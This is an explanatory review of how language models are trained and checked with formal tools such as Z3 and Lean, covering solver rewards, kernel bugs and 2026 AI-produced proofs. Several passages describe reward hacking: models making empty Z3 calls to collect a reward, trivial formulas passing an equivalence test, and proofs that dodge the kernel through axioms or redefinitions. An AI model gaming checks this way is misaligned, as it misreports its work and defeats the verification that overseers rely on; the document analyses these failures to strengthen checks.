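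Programs that compute the answer afresh also often repeat the chain of thought's mistake. Of the about 57 fresh programs that were wrong, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. A likely reason is that the model misread the problem once and used that reading in both the chain of thought and the program, although the labelling model may also have counted some programs as fresh when they had copied the answer.

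### Hiding the values until the program runs

Warning the models against solving the problem in prose reduced solver-like behavior by only about a quarter and did not change accuracy. The warnings almost eliminated GPT-OSS's 40 hard-coded day plans, but one warning increased its partly fixed plans from 11 to 15. In the partly fixed plans, the program computed the times but followed an order of meetings that the model had chosen beforehand.

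Removing the values from the problem worked much better. Instead of reading that Nicole has a meeting from 9:00 to 9:30, the model read that Person2 has a meeting from T3 to T2. The numbering was random, so it gave no clue to the order of the times. The program received the actual values in a table only when it ran:

```
busy = {"Person2": [("T3", "T2"), ("T4", "T6")]}
start = VALUES["T3"]
```

When the times are hidden, a model can't work out which slots are free or hard-code an answer, but it can still write a program that compares the times. With values hidden, solver-like text fell by 97%, from an average of 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy didn't fall, presumably because most programs had been repeating the model's search anyway. It rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS's day plans in Python, from 66% to 82%. GPT-OSS solved 28 problems only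 when values were hidden, and in 13 of these its earlier program had copied from the chain of thought.

The team tested this on only two models and the two scheduling sets, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem. A FOLIO problem consists of statements such as "all managers have access", which contain no obvious values to hide. Hiding values also doesn't prevent mistranslation, since a model can reverse a comparison between T3 and T2 as easily as one between 9:00 and 9:30.

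### Training a model to use tools

Another approach is to train the model to use the solver well. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with a Python interpreter. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate solutions in which code replaced the calculations. They then used reinforcement learning, letting the model run code in the middle of its chain of thought and giving it 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 after 400 training steps, compared with 40.0% after 1,080 steps for the same model trained without code.

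Feng and colleagues did not reward the model for writing code that runs, to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended work. But a right answer earned the same reward whether or not the accompanying code had produced it.

*SAT-RL* adds a reward for the translation itself. The training has three steps:

1. **Worked examples.** A program generates puzzles of 16 types, such as Sudoku and graph colouring, each with solver code that is known to be correct. The model imitates 1,260 of these examples. Some ask whether a solution exists, and others ask for a solution or for the number of solutions.
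2. **Practice.** The model makes eight attempts at each of 1,575 new puzzles and can run solver code several times in each attempt. The prompt names one of five solvers, chosen at random, and lists what each logical variable stands for.
3. **Reward.** A program scores each attempt, and the scores feed group-relative reinforcement learning.

The score is the sum of four parts:

| What the program checks | Reward |
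|---|---|
| The answer is in the required format | 0.1 |
| The answer is right | 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", slightly less than −1 if wrong |
| The last solver call runs and uses the named solver | 0.1 |
| The formula in that call is equivalent to the true one | 1 |

The practice puzzles have yes-or-no answers, so a pure guess scores slightly below zero on average, and admitting ignorance is better. A right answer earns up to 1.2 points with a wrong formula and 2.2 with an equivalent one.

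The fourth reward is possible because the practice puzzles began as formulas. For *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated random formulas and had GPT-4o turn each one into a story. For example, if one variable means that Carol performs rock and another that Bob performs jazz, a clause of the formula might become "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." The question is always whether all the conditions can be true together. The team discarded puzzles that failed a check by GPT-4o or a solver, but a few conditions may still not match the original formulas.

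### How the equivalence test works

One puzzle in *SAT-RL* concerns experiments by three scientists. Let a, b and c mean that Anna's, Ben's and Clara's experiments succeed. The true formula joins four conditions:

1. c ∨ ¬a
2. c ∨ ¬b
3. ¬c ∨ ¬b
4. c ∨ b

The model's program left out condition 1. To test whether this matters, Z3 searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false:

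(model's formula ∧ ¬true formula) ∨ (¬model's formula ∧ true formula)

No such situation exists. Conditions 2 and 4 together require Clara's experiment to succeed, whether or not Ben's does, which makes condition 1 true. The formulas are therefore equivalent, and the model received the full reward.

Leaving out condition 4 would have been a real error. If all three experiments fail, conditions 1 to 3 are true but condition 4 is false, so Z3 would have found a difference between the full and shortened lists. Both lists can be satisfied, so the program's answer would still have been right, and a reward for the answer alone would not have penalized the error.

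The test also accepts some formulas that are not translations of the text. The four conditions amount to saying that Clara's experiment succeeds and Ben's fails. A model that worked this out in its chain of thought and gave the solver only c ∧ ¬b would receive the full reward, although the solver would have nothing left to do. (This is harder on a typical SATBench puzzle, which has about 36 variables and 21 clauses.)

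The equivalence test is weakest for puzzles whose answer is "no". Their conditions contradict one another, and all contradictory formulas are equivalent, so the reward checks only that the model's formula has no solution. Even a ∧ ¬a would pass. *SAT-RL* doesn't report equivalence separately for these puzzles, and it doesn't measure how much its models solve in their chains of thought, so its results don't show whether the training reduces solver-like behavior.

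### Results of solver training

The main results, for a Qwen3.5 model with nine billion parameters, are:

| Training | SATBench | Enigmata | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| Worked examples only | 70.0% | – | – |
| ReTool's method | 83.5% | 47.9% | – |
| SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% | 88.3% |

The untrained model scored far below chance on SATBench because fewer than a fifth of its responses contained an answer in the required format. After SAT-RL training, which included more than 1,500 puzzles from the same generator as SATBench, the model beat Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 93.0% without that practice. On the unfamiliar puzzles in Enigmata, Claude scored 72.5%, well ahead of the trained model.

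SAT-RL beat ReTool's method on SATBench by nearly 14 points. Without the equivalence reward, SAT-RL's accuracy was six points lower, at 91.2%, so that reward explains less than half of the lead. The rest must come from other differences between the two set-ups. For example, SAT-RL's practice prompts named a solver and explained the variables, while the prompts for the ReTool version did neither.

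The equivalence reward had a larger effect on the formulas, raising the share equivalent to the true ones from 80.6% to 94.0%. Some solver calls came to do nothing but load Z3 and print "z3 imported", which was enough to earn the 0.1 points for a working call. The original ReTool did not give this reward, but the version in this comparison did.

Models might not exploit formal tools in this way unless a reward encourages it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems in Lean and found no systematic gaming when a model wrote the formalization and the proof together. Between 94% and 98% of the models' definite verdicts were right.

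The worked examples mattered most. Without them, accuracy on SATBench was 54.9%, close to guessing. Naming a random solver made almost no difference to SATBench accuracy. But when the model could choose, more than 99% of its calls went to Z3, and its Enigmata score fell from 59.9% to 52.7%.

SAT-RL's 12-point lead over ReTool's method on Enigmata came mostly from puzzles that require a sequence of moves (46.0% against 22.9%) and from grid puzzles (53.4% against 38.6%). On the puzzles classed as logic, the two methods were level at about 83%. These figures come from a single trained model for each method, the one that had done best on SATBench, so another training run might give a different gap.

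The gain on AIME 2025 was four more right answers in 240 attempts. Both before and after training, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once, so there was little room for improvement.

### Training without a correct formula

The equivalence reward requires a correct formula and a list that connects its variables with the text. Some technical tasks can supply the formula. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward to train a small model to predict which inputs make a program run slowest, with correct formulas from a program-analysis tool. But a contract or a company policy doesn't come with a correct formula, which is why a model is needed to translate it.

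A model can also create its own training problems. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model in one role proposes an optimization problem, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. In the other role, it sees only the description and writes a mathematical statement of the problem and code that solves it. Separate checks score the statement and the code, so the model can't neglect either. The formal version exists from the start, as in SATBench, so this method doesn't help with texts that people have already written.

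In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use Z3 without giving them any formulas known to be correct. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempted each training problem several times with Z3, without seeing the answer. The team kept an attempt only if its answer was right, Z3 had returned a verdict, and the program was nontrivial and related to the text. Smaller models learned to imitate the 10,785 attempts that passed, then learned from pairs of attempts to prefer passing ones to failing ones.

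After training, the models more often used the solver to prove a conclusion by refuting its negation, instead of only checking that the conclusion was consistent with the premises. In the four-billion-parameter model, the share of solver calls that returned "unsatisfiable" rose from 12.3% to 35.3%, while the share that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%. On law school puzzles, the same model solved 56.0% of problems correctly in all four attempts, up from 3.5%. A model with 27 billion parameters improved from 78.5% to 92.0%.

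The paper's headline figure is less reliable. The smallest model's accuracy reportedly rose from 85.6% to 97.0% across 37 test sets with 7,254 problems. In a separate experiment, the same trained model averaged 60.3% on 1,000 problems, 200 from each of five of those sets. If those problems were among the 7,254, even a perfect score on the rest would give an overall average of only 94.5%. The two experiments must have used different problems or scored them differently.

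That second experiment also tested what each part of the method contributed. Models trained to imitate only the final answers got all four attempts right on 12.6% of the problems, compared with 40.9% for models trained to imitate the whole exchange with Z3. Dropping the checks for trivial or unconnected programs lowered the 40.9% only slightly, to 40.3%.

Passing those checks is also weak evidence that a formula is correct. They look for words from the problem in the program, so they can catch an empty call like the one that only loads Z3. They would not catch GPT-4's mistake in the golf puzzle, because the reversed constraint Dan > Eve contains the same two names as the correct one.

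## What does machine-checked proof add in mathematics?

In mathematics, people can write and inspect the formal statement of a theorem once, and a proof assistant can then check any number of attempted proofs.

Mathematics also suits an outside checker because proofs are much harder to find than to check. Sometimes a short calculation is enough to check a result. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns whether certain polynomial maps can always be reversed. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the formula fits in a single social media post, so other mathematicians could easily check it. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI on open problems. They therefore require the proof in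 Lean, so that a program can check the argument.

### Which part does Lean check?

The argument about Alex from the start makes a short Lean theorem:

```
theorem alex_has_access
    (Person : Type) (alex : Person)
    (Manager Access : Person → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ x, Manager x → Access x)
    (fact : Manager alex) :
    Access alex :=
  rule alex fact
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the last line is the proof. Lean treats `rule` as a function that turns a proof that someone is a manager into a proof that the same person has access. The last line applies `rule` to Alex and `fact`. Lean's kernel, its small trusted core, confirms that the result is a proof of `Access alex`. If `fact` were a proof of `¬ Manager alex` instead, Lean would reject the last line because `rule` needs a proof that Alex is a manager.

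The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one its author meant. A blog post on how to read such claims, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem false therefore tends to be noticed when nobody can prove it, but one that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous because Lean can accept a proof of the wrong statement.

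An expert can read a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on many definitions. The Xena Project blog describes a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof. This evidence is stronger than usual because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false.

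People also need to compare the Lean theorem with the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

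Checking a proof takes little effort compared with finding it, but it can still require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, a blogger who tried to compile them ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it only because of a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. The developers posted a fix an hour after the bug report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, had also accepted the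 disproof because of an unrelated bug.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* how Claude models, under close supervision, wrote one of them and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. The program that compiles this kernel could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust. A false proof would have to get past every kernel that a user runs. In the Collatz case, two kernels failed on the same proof, though this took two separate bugs.

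A submission can also get around the kernel by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the check. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement and definitions. It accepts a proof only if the theorem is identical, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and everything passes a fresh kernel check.

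Machine-checked AI proofs have a good record so far. In November 2026, Anthropic models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit the remaining flaws in Lean to prove something false, but noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, whereas several without one had been retracted. Most of these results are only weeks or months old, so the comparison may change.

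### Training a prover with Lean as the grader

Training that checks only the final answer, as in Logic-RL, can reward a right answer reached by an invalid argument. Training with Lean avoids this problem for a fixed theorem, because the model gets a reward only if every step of its proof is valid.

An early large system of this kind was DeepSeek's, from April 2025. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, built its first training examples as follows:

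1. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, planned a proof in ordinary language and wrote an outline in Lean, with the word `sorry` standing in for each missing part.
2. A smaller model tried to prove the missing parts one by one.
3. When it had proved them all, the team joined the pieces into a complete proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's chain of thought.

The model was trained to imitate a few hundred of these examples, then trained further with group-relative reinforcement learning. It wrote 32 proofs for each theorem and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 for the rest. Early in training, an added penalty for proofs that left out parts of the model's plan improved accuracy on theorems that needed many steps.

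The largest version proved 82.4% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each problem, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American undergraduate competition.

By December 2025 ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) had solved 88% of PutnamBench. Its prover submits one lemma (an intermediate result) at a time and keeps those that Lean accepts, rather than writing a whole proof before testing it. It can also search Lean's mathematical library or run Python. In training, the reward was 1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise, and the team removed theorems that the model already proved easily or could not prove at all. Over about 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from roughly 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number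 of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

This prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, or 54%. The full system adds a model that writes a proof in ordinary language and another that turns it into a Lean outline. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma in the outline. The system revises the outline if a lemma is disproved, and breaks a lemma down further if the prover can do neither. The model that writes outlines needs a more complicated reward than the prover, because Lean can confirm that an outline is valid but not that its lemmas are useful. Language models therefore judge the lemmas, and the outline gets no reward if they find one false.

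Errors in formal statements affect these systems too. The ByteDance team found serious formalization errors in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, and excluded several misstated Erdős problems from another test.

There is little controlled evidence on whether practice with Lean proofs improves reasoning in ordinary language. In both systems, plans in ordinary language helped guide formal proofs, which is the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues compared their prover with DeepSeek-V3 on 15 AIME problems. The prover was given the correct answers and proved six of them in Lean, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answers in ordinary language and found eight. Because the tasks were different, the comparison doesn't show how Lean training affected the model's ordinary reasoning. A useful experiment would train two copies of a model for the same amount of time, one on Lean proofs and the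 other on written mathematics, and test both on arguments in English. Additional Logic Training did improve scores outside logic, but its proofs were in English and used short, artificial rules.

### What the checker contributed in 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. A cube, for example, has three dimensions, six sides and a diameter of three. Kalai (2026) explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the conjecture was that a single polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides bounds the diameter of every polytope. In 2010, Kalai led a collaborative attempt to settle it.

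This counterexample is far larger than Alpöge's short formula. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts cites an AI model's answer that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, which would make it impossible to check by listing its corners. Specialists had disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, so their expectations gave no reason to trust the result either. Huiberts, who studies the closely related simplex method for solving optimization problems, believed the result because it had a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. Lean let a specialist accept the result within days, whereas the field would otherwise have had to wait for someone to work through the argument.

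In the case of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, people read the proof as well. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of 0s and 1s and return a value between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the value when that bit flips, averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

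Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5², or 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.2², or 0.02. Under the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree, no matter how many bits there are. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

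A research system from the startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence), running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean accepted that proof and, later, a stronger version. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had reason to be careful, since he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

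Lean had already confirmed a bound for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but its certificate doesn't show why the conjecture is true. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, the experts Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) arranged the argument in four main steps and connected each to earlier work. They deliberately proved a weaker bound than the one Lean had confirmed, to make the ideas easier to follow.

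Mathematicians checked the disproof of the unit distance conjecture before it was formalized in Lean. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians expected arrangements based on a square grid to be essentially the best. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones, and OpenAI announced the result after outside mathematicians had checked the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues then published a shorter version that they had verified themselves in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, and traced its key ideas to earlier work in number theory. About a week after the announcement, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reported a Lean version. Several leading mathematicians already supported the result by then, so the formal proof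 mainly guarded against the possibility that they had all missed an error.

A Lean certificate may cover only part of a group of papers. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, while the papers state that there are infinitely many. The papers also give two proofs, and Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind one of them, points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that only the other has a Lean version. One checked counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, even if the unchecked proof contains an error.

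Bastounis and colleagues distinguish finding any Lean proof of a fixed statement from translating a whole text faithfully, which they regard as much harder. Any Lean proof of the statement is enough to establish the theorem, but the distinction matters for anyone who also wants to use the argument.

### When Lean proves an easier problem

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. When mathematicians discussed the result online in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Buzzard immediately asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right.

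Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was correct but Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier, later version, which omitted a condition. The solution was short, about as hard as a competition problem, and apparently had no bearing on the harder version in the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the later version. If so, the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote but not what he meant, so checking it against his text would not have revealed the difference.

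A single word can have several formal meanings. Erdős problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians define density in more than one way, and three readings of the problem can be good translations of the English. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI prover disproved part of the problem under one reading and proved it under a second, while the third is still open.

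For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom therefore chose the reading closest to each problem's intended meaning, which was usually the hardest reading. The test contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. People had already formalized 50 of them for a public library, and Bloom reviewed machine translations of the other 18. With one attempt and $300 for each conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. Progress since then has been quick. OpenAI proved the sunflower conjecture, which is in the test, on the same day that it disproved the Hirsch conjecture.

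A model may have the right idea but fail to prove a theorem in Lean because its argument relies on results missing from Lean's library and its budget runs out before it can prove them.

### Why law, medicine and everyday text are harder

A checker is most useful when the deduction is long compared with the statement. A mathematician can read a statement of a few lines, or at worst a few thousand, and rely on the kernel to check a proof with millions. In ordinary life the deduction is usually the shorter of the two. Suppose there is a medical rule against giving amoxicillin to patients who are allergic to penicillin, and Pat's record mentions a reaction to penicillin. The deduction takes one step, and few models would get it wrong. The hard questions, which Lean can't answer, are whether Pat's mild rash twenty years ago was an allergy and whether the record is accurate.

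Mathematicians can also settle an ambiguity by choosing a definition, as they do with "density". A court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care has to work out what that phrase already covers, not pick whichever definition makes the case easiest to formalize. People may still disagree after reading the formal version.

Exceptions are also hard to formalize. In Lean's logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, but a new test result can overturn a doctor's reasonable conclusion. A formal version of the doctor's reasoning would have to list every exception in advance or represent degrees of evidence with numbers, which could themselves be wrong.

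Training is also harder because medical records don't come with trusted statements that Lean could use to grade a model's attempts. Rewarding a model for proving its own translations could encourage it to make corrections silently.

Company policies are closer to mathematics because people can review the rules once and use them many times, as Amazon's customers do. But each new question involves its own facts, which a person or program has to translate correctly.
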